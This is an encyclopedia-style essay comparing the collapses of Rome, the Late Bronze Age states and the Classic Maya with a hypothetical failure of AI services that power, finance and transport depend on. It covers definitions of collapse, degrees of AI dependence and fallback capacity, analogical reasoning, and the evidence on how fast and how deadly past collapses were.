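# How Premodern Collapses Differ from the Breakdown of an AI-Dependent World

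## What collapse means and what it is for a world to depend on AI

Societal collapse is the rapid and lasting loss of a society's political and economic complexity. The best-known cases are the fall of the Western Roman Empire, the end of the Late Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean and the end of the Classic Maya kingdoms. People have long looked for lessons about their own time in these cases, especially Rome. The archaeologist Tainter (1988) noted in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* that some early twentieth-century historians treated Rome's last years almost as current affairs.

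People now ask whether events would follow the ancient pattern if power, water, transport, finance and food distribution came to rely on artificial intelligence and the AI then failed. "Breakdown" here means the failure of AI services and of whatever depends on them, not AI systems seizing power. A world that dependent on AI is still hypothetical, so much of the answer depends on how "collapse" and "dependence" are defined.

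### What counts as a collapse

Most later writers start from Tainter's definition, even when they reject it. He considers a society to have collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A level is "established" if the society had held it, or been developing toward it, for more than one or two generations. The Carolingian Empire of early medieval Europe did not meet this condition, so Tainter treats its end as a failed attempt at empire-building. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and "significant" means a substantial loss of political structure. Tainter classes slower or smaller losses as weakness and decline.

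Complexity here means how many distinct roles a society contains and how steeply it ranks them. When it drops, occupations become less specialised, central control loosens, and less trade and information pass between a centre and its outskirts. Monumental building declines, and each government holds a smaller territory. Tainter does not require every sign in every case. The loss is also measured relative to the society's size, so collapse can happen to a chiefdom that breaks up into feuding villages as well as to an empire.

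An outage is a temporary loss of a service, after which the same system resumes, such as a three-day power cut after a storm. A crisis can be much more serious and still fall short of collapse. In the third century AD, civil war, economic trouble, invasion and plague nearly broke the Roman Empire apart, but Diocletian and Constantine restored order and the empire survived.

A change of regime replaces the rulers, or the rules by which they govern, and may leave the rest of society working as well as before or better. In *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse*, Steel, Phillips and colleagues (2024) use the example of a dictatorship that becomes a democracy. Central control weakens, but if the economy improves and corruption falls, it would not make sense to call the change a collapse. Extinction is at the other extreme, because it leaves no one to live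 in a simpler society. Even if Greece lost 90 percent of its population after its Bronze Age palaces fell, the highest estimate Tainter reports, there were still people who farmed, moved and eventually built states again.

Tainter's definition doesn't mention suffering, and some philosophers think that is a mistake. Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, define collapse in terms of harm to people. On their account, a society collapses when it loses so much of its collective capacity that it can no longer meet the basic needs of most of its population, and when the loss is hard to reverse. Collective capacity is the material and organisational ability to provide things like food, shelter and security. It need not belong to the state, since local authorities, firms and trade networks can keep people supplied when a government fails. Whether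 a society has collapsed also depends on the size of its population. Farms that once fed a million people and can now feed only a hundred thousand have collapsed as a food system, although the same harvest would have been ample for a smaller society.

Whether the Byzantine, or eastern Roman, Empire collapsed in the seventh century depends on the definition used. It cut its government drastically and reorganised its economy around self-sufficient manors. Tainter thinks this simplification rejuvenated the empire and saved it from collapse. But Steel and colleagues point out that his own definition seems to imply that it did collapse, because it quickly lost a great deal of established complexity. Tainter could answer that the drop was too small to count as a step down to a lower level. The needs-based definition avoids this difficulty, because the empire had not collapsed if the smaller state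 could still protect and feed most of its people.

A country can also collapse under the needs-based definition but not under the other. This would happen if an industrial country's food distribution stopped and proved very hard to restart while its ministries and courts were still in place.

### The three ancient cases

Around 1200 BC, several states of the eastern Mediterranean ended. The Hittite Empire, which had covered most of Anatolia (now Turkey), Syria and Cyprus, disappeared along with its written records. In Greece, the palaces of the Mycenaean kingdoms fell one after another, and by 1050 BC their centralised administration, craftsmen and writing were gone.

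The Roman Empire split permanently into western and eastern halves in AD 395. The western half lost province after province to invading peoples, and its last emperor lost his throne in 476. Imperial government ended in the West, while the East continued as the Byzantine Empire.

The Classic Maya lived in kingdoms in the lowlands of what are now southern Mexico, Guatemala and Belize. Trouble began in key regions around AD 800. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, by Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, dates the end of the Classic period to between 900 and 1000. In this collapse, the rule of divine kings ended, or at least shrank drastically.

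Scholars still disagree about whether to call what happened to the Maya a collapse. Those who do often point to the loss of population, while others hold that a class of warring kings fell and Maya society adapted. Under the needs-based definition, the answer depends on whether people died of hunger, disease and war or moved away in search of a better life, which is hard to establish a thousand years later. Florian Jehn, who writes the online literature review Existential Crunch, thinks much of this dispute is semantic. Scholars who prefer "transformation" usually accept that the society lost complexity and question only whether the loss was quick, large and permanent enough to count as a collapse.

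That is a practical reason to use "collapse" only for the loss of complexity, which leaves traces such as abandoned palaces and vanished scripts, and to ask separately how people fared. The second question is still necessary because most people who worry about losing AI worry about hunger and cold much more than about how many administrative tiers survive.

### Three degrees of dependence on AI

An AI-dependent world is one in which essential services cannot run at their normal level without AI. A service can depend on AI to different degrees, as in the case of a bank that screens payments for fraud and money laundering. At the lowest degree, AI assists people, so a model flags odd payments and employees decide what to do. At the middle degree, AI runs the service but people could still run it without AI. The model blocks payments without anyone's approval, but the bank maintains its older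 rule-based software and has staff who know how to use it. At the highest degree, AI also runs the service, but people could not take over because the bank has scrapped the old software and no longer has staff with the expertise.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) uses a similar example in a scheme that sorts financial firms' AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and delay, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, and "irreducible" if no workable fallback exists. The last two classes correspond closely to the middle and highest degrees above. The first differs because substitutability protects a firm if one supplier fails but not if every supplier fails at once, so a firm with substitutable dependencies could still be unable to work without AI.

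A service in the middle degree still depends on AI. Its staff might keep it running by hand at half the usual volume, but they cannot reach the normal level without AI.

People can also easily slip from the middle degree into the highest without deciding to. Shelby describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers and whose staffed contact centre could take over if the assistant failed. Each cut to the centre saves money, but at some point the centre becomes too small to do the job. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when it is listed in the firm's records but lacks the people, competence or rehearsal it needs. The general test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, even if they have the right to do so on paper.

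Any fallback depends partly on human skill, and people lose skills they don't use. Research summarised in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) finds that this happens faster for tasks that need thought and accuracy than for physical ones. For example, airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control of the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Switching the machine off does not bring the skill back, a problem that *AI Debris* (2026) calls "capability debris". Much of the evidence behind both papers concerns older kinds of automation, and some of it dates from the 1980s and 1990s, so any estimate of how fast AI erodes skill in a control room or a bank is still an extrapolation. Some of the loss can be prevented, and regulators in aviation and nuclear power encourage or require workers to have practised recently.

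Some tasks are beyond people, however well trained. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing electrical load within milliseconds, which is faster than people can act. Conventional automatic controls might be able to do it, and technical guidance cited in the paper covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. For tasks this fast, an operator is therefore less dependent on AI if it has kept simpler machinery as well as trained people.

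People can also lose AI while it is still running. Shelby worries mainly about a model that keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. Monitoring that checks only whether the service is up will miss this, and staff who could have taken over may not learn that they need to.

### How far dependence had gone by late 2026

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that AI is "becoming essential" to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Their wording suggests that this dependence is still incomplete. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. Placing a sector on the three-degree scale takes some inference, because reports of adoption usually describe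 what AI does and seldom record whether staff could manage without it.

The power sector uses AI in the widest range of roles. In some, AI only assists with planning. US officials use it to find weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Losing those tools would make planning worse but would not interrupt the power supply. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that utilities also use AI to balance load and spot anomalies. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* describes uses across infrastructure that range from dashboards for industrial control systems to real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions.

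Real-time load management has the middle degree of dependence where operators have kept conventional controls, and the highest where they have not. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation for such split-second tasks but would require human approval before AI restores or reconfigures a failed service. Utilities may or may not follow this recommendation.

Transport falls mostly in the lower two degrees. Operators use AI to coordinate traffic and predict disruption, but dispatchers and controllers could take this work back with some loss of efficiency. Autonomous vehicles and ships depend on AI more because it does the driving or steering. They belong in the middle degree as long as enough qualified drivers and crews remain to take over.

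The evidence on communications is thinner. Pendleton and colleagues single out the protection of networks, which suggests that dependence here lies between assistance and the middle degree. Going back to human defenders may be harder than it looks, because attackers also have AI. Shelby reports that British financial authorities warned in May 2026 that the cyber capabilities of frontier models already exceed those of a skilled human practitioner. AI in turn depends on telecommunications, power and water for its data centres.

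Finance has the most data on AI use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms already used AI. Only about 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, and most models served functions of low importance. These figures are now old, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says a new survey is under way.

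Later reports suggest much deeper use. Cambridge CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming a "central, structural component" of the financial system. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, or roughly 58% of firms overall. The increase from one in fifty is smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure counts uses and the later one counts firms. A bank that uses a single autonomous agent for a minor office task counts fully toward the 58%. Much of finance can fairly be placed in the middle degree, with particular services in the highest wherever a firm has discarded its fallback.

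How deeply a sector depends on AI is separate from how much harm losing its service would cause. Finance may depend on AI more than the power grid does, but more is at stake if the grid fails. Pendleton and colleagues observe that when a model fails at a bank, a customer might get a needless fraud alert, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water.

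The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has moved from advising to operating in several essential services, but not that the world fully depends on it. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, arguing that the sector already functions that way (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). Whether people could take back control of the services AI now operates depends on fallbacks that outsiders can rarely inspect.

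### Four differences to test

A lesson from Rome or the Maya applies today only if the conditions that made it true are still present. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that removes such a condition. Four possible disanalogies matter most for the loss of AI. The first is whether failure stays within a region or spreads across the world. The second is whether any outside society remains largely intact and able to help, absorb or replace the one that fell. The third is how many people could feed themselves, or be fed by their neighbours, once normal food supply stopped. The fourth is how quickly services fail compared with how long stocks last and repairs take.

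## Stating a lesson from history so that it can be tested

To be testable, a lesson from an ancient collapse needs to state what happened, the mechanism that produced it, and the conditions the mechanism needed. These lessons usually circulate as slogans, such as "connected societies fall together", and it is hard to say what evidence would count against them.

The Late Bronze Age states are an example. In a 2019 essay for Aeon, Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, summarises the archaeologist Eric Cline's account of their collapse. On this account, trade made the region prosperous but also tied its states together, so earthquakes, war, climate change and revolts could bring them down one after another. Several states fell within about a century, and the proposed mechanism is that trouble in one state hurt others that relied on trading with it. That could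 happen only if the states needed goods they could neither make nor buy elsewhere, and if the shocks came faster than they could adjust.

A critic can now dispute whether the states fell together, whether their fall was related to trade, or whether the modern world meets all the conditions. Archaeologists and historians have to settle the first two points. The last one depends on how arguments by analogy work.

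### Which differences defeat a lesson

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. One case, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Here the source is an ancient collapse and the target is the loss of AI in a world that depends on it.

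The philosopher Mary Hesse compared cases using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is everything the two cases are known to share, such as trade between states, which existed in the Bronze Age and exists now. The negative analogy is every known difference, such as the fact that most Romans farmed and most people today do not. The neutral analogy consists of features of the earlier case that may or may not have a counterpart in the later one. For example, ancient communities could carry on with hand labour when their rulers fell, but it is often unknown whether the staff of an AI-run utility could do the same, so for now this feature is neutral.

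A lesson from history should be judged by whether the reason behind it holds in the new case, not by counting similarities and subtracting differences. English and Scottish law gives an example. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who became ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed reasonable care because the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, although lifts and ginger beer have almost nothing in common. The principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, which is much more like a lift, because he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, says more generally that the relations have to match but the things related need not look alike.

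Hesse required a causal link within the source between the shared features and the feature carried over to the target. She also ruled out an analogy if the target lacked any of the source's essential properties or causes. For example, physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with a flowing fluid, but in her view the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat is not conserved.

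The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks this is too strict, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. A box differs from a rectangle in many basic ways, but the rectangle with the most area for a given perimeter is a square, and that is a good reason to suspect that the box with the most volume for a given surface area is a cube. Bartha starts with the connection in the source (for the square, the steps of a proof) and asks which features it relied on. The analogy fails if the target is known to lack one of them, which he calls a critical disanalogy. Other differences don't weaken the analogy. Rome's lack of electricity doesn't matter to a lesson about how emperors lost tax revenue when provinces broke away, though it may matter a great deal to a lesson about how people found water.

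If a condition the argument depends on is missing, the argument fails, but this doesn't prove the opposite conclusion, since the same result could come about in some other way. A difference can also make a lesson stronger. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which somewhat supports the idea of life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but the case for life at that time is stronger because cold hinders life. Similarly, if states today rely on one another more than Bronze Age states did, the difference strengthens the lesson about connected societies.

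The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule makes analogies valid and that each one rests on facts about the particular case. Breaking a lesson into three parts doesn't provide such a rule, but it does identify which facts to look for.

### A worked example

Kemp argues that collapse often left ordinary people better off. For the Western Roman Empire, he cites skeletons that were taller and healthier after the fall. His claim is about the past, though it sounds like good news for anyone worried about losing AI.

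In an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp offers three explanations. Where the population fell, labour became scarce and workers could demand better terms, as they did after the Black Death. People who moved out of the empire's reach no longer had to focus on grain, which Rome had encouraged as a tax crop, and ate more meat and other animal foods. They also escaped a very greedy elite. Kemp says the richest 1.5 percent took around a third of Rome's output by the end, and that taxes made it hard for farmers to raise large families. If the population fell through deaths, only the survivors gained from the scarcity of labour.

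Those gains depended on at least three conditions. People needed land within reach. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, estimates that around 90 percent of the Roman Empire's people were rural farmers even at its height, whereas more than half of humanity now lives in cities. Kemp's theory also holds that rulers grow powerful where people cannot easily leave, and Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, reports that Kemp thinks borders and surveillance now confine people more than ever. The test of who could feed themselves bears directly on this condition, as does the test of how far failure spreads, because people who leave need a region that still works.

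They also needed the skill to farm. The test of who could feed themselves covers this too, but how quickly people can learn also matters. An office worker might learn to grow potatoes in a year or two, which helps only if stored food or outside supplies last that long.

The remaining condition is that the state took more from people than it gave them. Otchere (2026), in *‘Goliath's Curse’*, calls Kemp's view of the state debatable, and the balance must have varied within a single empire. Conquest paid for free grain in the city of Rome, so a poor citizen there could lose a benefit that a heavily taxed farmer in the provinces never had. An AI failure could also stop water and power while leaving the tax office in place, so people would still be taxed after losing those services. The test of speed shows how long they could manage without them, and modern breakdowns offer some evidence of what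 people gain and lose when a state itself fails.

### Why Kemp expects the next collapse to be worse

In 2019 Kemp argued that past collapses were often slow and mild, with people and culture continuing for many years, but he does not think a collapse today would be as mild. He cited the Maya, whose decline he said took three centuries. Some of the mildness he found comes from counting such slow declines as collapses. Tainter's definition excludes them, and Kemp's 2025 book also requires the loss to be relatively rapid. A gentle decline over 300 years is little evidence of how people would experience a fast one.

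He gave four reasons in 2019 for expecting worse:

- People rely more on state infrastructure.
- They have lost basic survival skills, and groups and institutions now hold much of the knowledge that individuals once had.
- Weapons are far more destructive.
- Dense networks make failure of the whole system more likely.

For the first, he cited the New York blackout of July 1977, when police arrested 4,500 looters, and remarked that few New Yorkers would have noticed a loss of electricity in 1877. This is the weakest part of the case, because Kemp blames the looting partly on the economic troubles of the 1970s, and his later book treats the idea that people turn violent once authority disappears as a myth. But a city that needs electricity to pump its water is vulnerable even if everyone behaves well.

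By 2025 Kemp's argument put more weight on scale. *Goliath's Curse* notes that an average European uses around 230,000 calories of energy a day, against about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer, and that wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. Collapse also tended to hit cities hardest, and the world is now more urban than ever. *Societal Collapse* (Dahl, 2025), a review that draws partly on press coverage, adds that earlier collapses were regional and most people could go back to farming, whereas today's specialised populations share a single global system. Kemp calls this predicament a "rungless ladder", because the higher a society climbs, the further it falls. According to Resilience's *Remember David* (2026), he also thinks that collapses have become rarer even as the risk of a global one has grown.

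Infrastructure, lost skills, networks and urban food supply all concern dependence on technology. They are the reasons most relevant to AI, but they did not begin with it. New York's 1977 blackout did not involve AI, and long before chatbots existed, few city dwellers could have fed themselves. Comparing Rome with an AI-dependent world therefore mixes two changes, industrialisation and the later handover of industrial systems to AI. To isolate what AI adds, it is better to compare an AI-dependent world with an industrial society that loses the same services but still has people who know how to run them.

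Nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases are a separate group because they would threaten a modern society even if it had never adopted AI. Kemp includes AI itself among these new threats, but there he mainly means harm from working AI, such as a system nobody can control.

Nuclear weapons are the starkest difference. Nobody in the fifth century could destroy a distant city in an afternoon, but governments now stockpile around 10,000 nuclear warheads. Nuclear war could cause a collapse. The *White Paper* from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warns that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures in food, water and power far beyond the blast zones. A collapse with some other cause could also leave weapons in the hands of desperate leaders or poorly paid guards. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell, along with 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium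 and highly enriched uranium, and Kemp notes that the authorities failed to keep all of this material under control. Nobody detonated a warhead during the break-up, so this case gives more reason to fear that nuclear material will leak than that weapons will be used.

The lesson about ordinary people assumes that the fighting leaves survivors with land they can farm. Nobody needed to state this condition for Rome, but nuclear weapons put it at risk. That is equally true with or without AI, so anyone who counts it as a danger of depending on AI has to show that losing AI would make nuclear war, or the loss of control over weapons, more likely.

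### Errors in choosing and reading cases

If researchers study only societies that fell, almost anything those societies had in common can look like a cause. Wismayer reports that, according to Kemp, signs of growing inequality came before almost every decline or collapse. Yet Kemp also cites a study of about 48 past societies in which inequality averaged around three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, roughly where he places late Rome. If that was normal, Rome's level of inequality cannot by itself explain why it fell. Rising inequality might still be a warning sign, but testing that requires checking how often inequality rose without a collapse following.

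Larger datasets help with this. Kemp's Mortality of States project began with about 440 states. He and his colleagues used the data to test whether states grow more fragile with age, and found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years or so and then stayed high. Only a small share of the states ended in societal collapse, so the finding doesn't show when societies are likely to collapse.

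The surviving records are a biased sample too. Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in Egypt around 2100 BC, left an inscription describing all of Upper Egypt dying of hunger and people eating their children. Kemp finds little evidence of mass starvation and points out that Ankhtifi was presenting himself as the region's saviour. Discounting what officials wrote still does not show how farmers lived, because most farmers left no writing.

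Hindsight causes a different mistake, because once people know that an empire fell, its earlier troubles look like steps toward the end. Rome recovered from its third-century crisis, but if it had fallen then, its fall would now seem inevitable. As far as Kemp can tell, nobody living under the Roman, Han or Bronze Age states foresaw their collapse. He still writes that such societies "contain the seeds of their own demise", a claim that is hard to test when the states in his survey lasted anywhere from four years to more than a thousand. It is fairer to ask what an observer could have known at the time, and whether the same signs appeared in societies that recovered.

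Vivid cases also get more weight than they deserve. Kemp objects that Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) relies on five historical examples, four of them small, isolated communities. Even the account of the best-known example may be wrong. Diamond blamed the people of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) for destroying their own environment, but Kemp says they lived sustainably until colonialism and disease devastated them in the nineteenth century. Kemp considers the Late Bronze Age a closer match for today because its states had strong political and trade ties. But it is only one case, and like Rome and the Maya, it became famous because the fall was so dramatic. Such cases can show how a mechanism worked and what conditions it needed, but a much wider sample is needed to show how often the mechanism operated.

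## Checking whether the lesson is true of the past

People who find ancient collapse reassuring usually believe that it stayed within one region, took generations and left most people alive to farm. The evidence supports the first belief well. Whether collapse was slow depends on what historians choose to time, and the evidence on survival is poor.

### How much of the world fell

Davies (2024) argues in *From Regions to the World* that premodern crises stayed local because no global civilisation existed. Several civilisations traded with one another, but too little to merge into one system, so one could break down while the others carried on. In his view, a single global system has formed only in the past two and a half centuries.

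The ancient cases fit this. At its peak the Roman Empire covered 5 to 6 million square kilometres and ruled 60 to 70 million people, according to *Goliath's Curse*. That is about 4 percent of the Earth's land. Only the western half of the empire fell in the fifth century, and the eastern half lasted roughly another thousand years.

The Late Bronze Age states stretched from Greece to Mesopotamia and did not all suffer equally. The Hittite Empire broke up into small quarrelling states, while Egypt's pharaohs lost much of their power but kept a kingdom. The Maya collapse covered less ground. It was severe in the central lowlands, an area of about 95,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Portugal. To the north, in Yucatán, a less complex Maya society grew up afterwards. Historians disagree about whether crises that struck several civilisations at once should count as one global crisis, but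 each of these three collapses had clear geographic limits.

Most people also lived outside the towns, which collapse tended to hit hardest. Around nine in ten Romans lived in the countryside, so the emptying of towns directly uprooted a minority. No estimate for Mycenaean Greece is as well supported. Maya cities had gardens and fields between the houses, so it is hard to separate town from countryside.

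### How long a collapse takes

Tainter counts a decline as a collapse only if it happens within a few decades. Davies says that the collapse of a civilisation typically lasted at least seventy years and often as long as two centuries, and he thinks "decomposition" is a better word for it. In 2019, Kemp put the Maya collapse at three centuries. Davies builds on Tainter's theory, but the typical collapse he describes would be too slow to meet Tainter's definition.

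Much of the disagreement comes from when each writer dates the start and end of a collapse. Davies includes the crisis that weakens a society as well as the break-up that follows. His account of the Maya begins in the early eighth century, with pressure on land, tension between classes and increasingly destructive wars. The collapse lasted almost three centuries if counted from then until 1000, the latest of the usual dates for the end of the Classic period, but only one century if counted from 800, when trouble began in key regions, until 900.

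How quickly a society collapsed also depends on which part of it is timed. Governments tended to fall first, within years or decades. Economies typically broke down within a century, while population and culture changed over several centuries. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp writes that the Bronze Age system fell in less than a hundred years, and that the Roman West went from a single emperor to a patchwork of kingdoms, also in less than a hundred years. China's Han dynasty fell within five years of a small popular uprising. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near modern St Louis, lost half its population in fifty years and was empty little more than a century later.

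Where people lived could matter as much as when. Kemp imagines a woman born in 360 in a prosperous market town in Roman Britain, with coins, soldiers and bathhouses. By the age of sixty, she would have been living in a country without large towns, currency or Roman administration. An aristocrat in southern France over the same years might have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes. The collapse of a whole civilisation can therefore fairly be called slow, even though a particular government or town within it may have fallen quickly.

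### The territory Rome seemed to lose in five years

Some measures make a collapse look faster than it was. In his 2019 BBC article *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?*, Kemp wrote that the Roman Empire covered 4.4 million square kilometres in 390 and only 2 million five years later. He gave this as evidence that collapse is often quick.

However, the empire split in 395, when the emperor Theodosius died and his two sons took half each. Egypt, Syria and Anatolia still had a Roman emperor, but a different one from Italy and Spain. The drop almost certainly comes from counting the whole empire in 390 and only its western half in 395. Kemp's next figure, zero by 476, is also true only of the West.

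Many area figures for Rome go back to Rein Taagepera, who began charting the growth and decline of empires in 1968. Tainter and the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins both used Taagepera's curve of Rome's territory. Roncone (2012), in *An Analysis of the Surface Area of the Western Roman Empire*, objects that Taagepera relied on approximations and did not first set rules for which territories to include. She listed the provinces and client kingdoms that belonged to the West at the division of 395 and traced that same set through time. The division causes no drop in her figures because they never included the eastern provinces.

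Even a better map shows only how much land an emperor held. Roncone treats the loss of territory as a symptom of Rome's collapse. The example of the aristocrat in southern France shows that a province could leave the empire while daily life there went on much as before.

### What hundreds of states show

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) offers a much wider sample and is the largest dataset of its kind. Kemp and a colleague combined surveys of historical empires, an encyclopedia of empire and two existing databases, one of which was Seshat, a large databank on past societies. The dataset lists when states began and ended, from Egypt around 3100 BC to 2021. States had to have institutions that could impose rules, authority that did not rest on one ruler's charisma, and territory beyond a single city. Kemp left out thirty societies because their dates or their statehood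 were too uncertain, including the Maya, whose collapse is one of the best known.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, took 324 premodern states from the dataset for the study of ageing in which Kemp took part. They used survival analysis, a method for studying deaths in living things and breakdowns in machines. Its central quantity is the hazard, which is the rate at which states that have reached a given age are ending. If S(t) is the share of states that survive to age t, the hazard is the speed at which that share is falling, divided by the share itself:

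h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

If states did not age, the hazard would be a constant, h, and the share surviving t years would be e^(−ht). With a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, about 61 percent of states would survive their first century, and about 61 percent of those remaining would survive each later century. By contrast, a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six to seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

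The rise in risk over a state's first 200 years or so, and the levelling-off that followed, fit neither pattern. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second sample, of 291 societies in Seshat, gave a similar result. An earlier study of only 42 empires had found that the risk did not change with age, and in 2019 Kemp was still citing statistical work in which collapse looked random and unrelated to age. Dynasties often end in succession disputes, which might have distorted the new result, but Kemp and his colleagues write in an article republished by the Bangladesh Post that the trend remains when dynasties are excluded.

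The phrase "shelf life" is misleading, though, because states don't expire at a set age. Their risk of ending stops rising at about two hundred years. Kemp's book gives an average lifespan of 326 years, or 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres, and a separate database of historical crises has an average of about 201. *The vulnerability of aging states* points out that some states can last for millennia because the risk levels off.

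The levelling may also have a purely statistical cause. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones will tend to end early, and those that reach 200 years will be a sturdier group. The average risk of ending could then level off even if each surviving state kept getting weaker.

Lifespans alone cannot show why the risk rises. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that exploit the population may contribute. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, thinks droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, whose effect depends on what is already happening inside a society.

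The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest provide some support for this. They went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population, maize growing and town life shrank and violence rose. According to Resilience, each recovery was slower than the one before. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, so the slowing is a sign that these societies were losing resilience.

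Most of these endings were not collapses. Kemp's list of endings includes Rome's change from republic to empire and the fall of Chinese dynasties to coups. Sabin Roman (2023) lists the kinds of complexity whose loss marks a collapse, including trade, the coordination of people and groups, and the political unity of a large territory, all of which can survive a coup.

Even an empire's end date can be disputed. The Byzantine Empire's lifespan differs by 249 years depending on whether it ended when Crusaders took Constantinople in 1204 or when the Turks took it in 1453. The researchers used a range of dates for such cases. Kemp says the dataset would be far more useful if it separated real collapses from changes of ruling elite. Until someone does that, the dataset is good evidence about how long governments last but weak evidence about how fast or deadly collapses were.

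### How many people died

Estimates of population loss can look catastrophic. Kemp's later essay for Aeon, *The rewards of ruin*, reports losses of up to 75 percent in Babylonia and 40 to 60 percent across Greece at the end of the Bronze Age. The Greek figure is well below the highest estimate Tainter gives, which is 90 percent. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to around 30,000, or to 20,000 according to the New Statesman (2020). But that fall of 97 or 98 percent took about four or five centuries, and it happened in one city that had lived on free grain from the state.

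For the Maya, even the population before the collapse is uncertain. In 2018 a team led by the archaeologist Marcello Canuto used laser scans of the forest floor to estimate that 7 to 11 million people had lived in the central lowlands, well above many older estimates. No one knows how many of them died.

Kemp thinks the figures for ancient population losses are probably too high. Researchers estimate them from the number of dated artefacts in an area, from drops in genetic diversity, or from written records such as censuses. All of these can show a loss when people have only moved. Farmers leave less behind than townspeople, so a family that moves from a city to a village may disappear from the archaeological record even if it lives well there.

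Censuses can also be unreliable because the state has stopped counting properly. One estimate based on census data put the deaths from the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 36 million, but its compiler later cut this to 13 million because of problems with the records.

Kemp argues that most people in a collapse would have moved rather than died, as they do today. Syria's civil war killed about 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million, more than twenty for each person killed. A fall in local population can therefore greatly overstate the number of deaths. But modern refugees can travel by road and may receive food from governments and aid agencies. Ancient families fleeing a famine had to reach a place with food to spare, usually on foot, and many more of them may have died on the way.

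Skeletons provide some evidence of violent deaths, which leave marks on bone. One study of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East, dating from 12,000 to 400 BC, found two main waves of violence, one when the first states emerged and another during the transition from the Bronze Age to the Iron Age. Kemp attributes the second wave to small groups of armed men trying to build new states, not to neighbours turning on one another. Even if he is right, the period was dangerous to live through.

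Many people can also die without a collapse. By most of the estimates that Davies cites, the plague that began in 541 killed 30 to 40 percent of the population around the eastern Mediterranean and in the Middle East, yet the Byzantine Empire survived, though barely. The Black Death killed around 40 percent of Europeans in four years, and European society changed profoundly but did not collapse. A society's complexity is therefore a poor guide to how many of its people survived.

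### Whether ordinary people fared better

Ankhtifi was not the only one to describe a collapse as worse than it seems to have been. The *Curse of Akkad*, a poem about the fall of a Near Eastern empire more than 4,000 years ago, describes the destruction of the empire's capital, although people went on living in the city and later kings ruled it. Official records were not neutral in good times either. When Egypt and the Hittites made peace in 1259 BC, each kept its own copy of the treaty, and the two copies differ on which side had begged for terms.

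Kemp uses bones and graves to find out how everyone else lived. Height is a rough guide to health because hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth. Mycenaean kings averaged 172.5 centimetres and their peasants 166.1. After the palaces fell, men across the eastern Mediterranean began to grow taller, and women's height, which had already been rising slowly, rose faster. Skeletons from continental Europe are also taller after Rome's fall, and they have fewer decayed teeth and fewer bone lesions from injury and infection.

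He also says that people in Italy were 8 centimetres shorter under Rome than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The 8 centimetres is the gap between their height and a projection, not a measured fall, and heights could not have kept rising at the same rate indefinitely.

Height is also hard to interpret. Women seem to have become shorter after the Black Death, and Kemp takes this too as a sign of better lives, because well-fed girls reach puberty earlier and stop growing sooner. He may be right, but if both increases and decreases in women's height can be signs of better lives, height alone cannot show whether lives improved.

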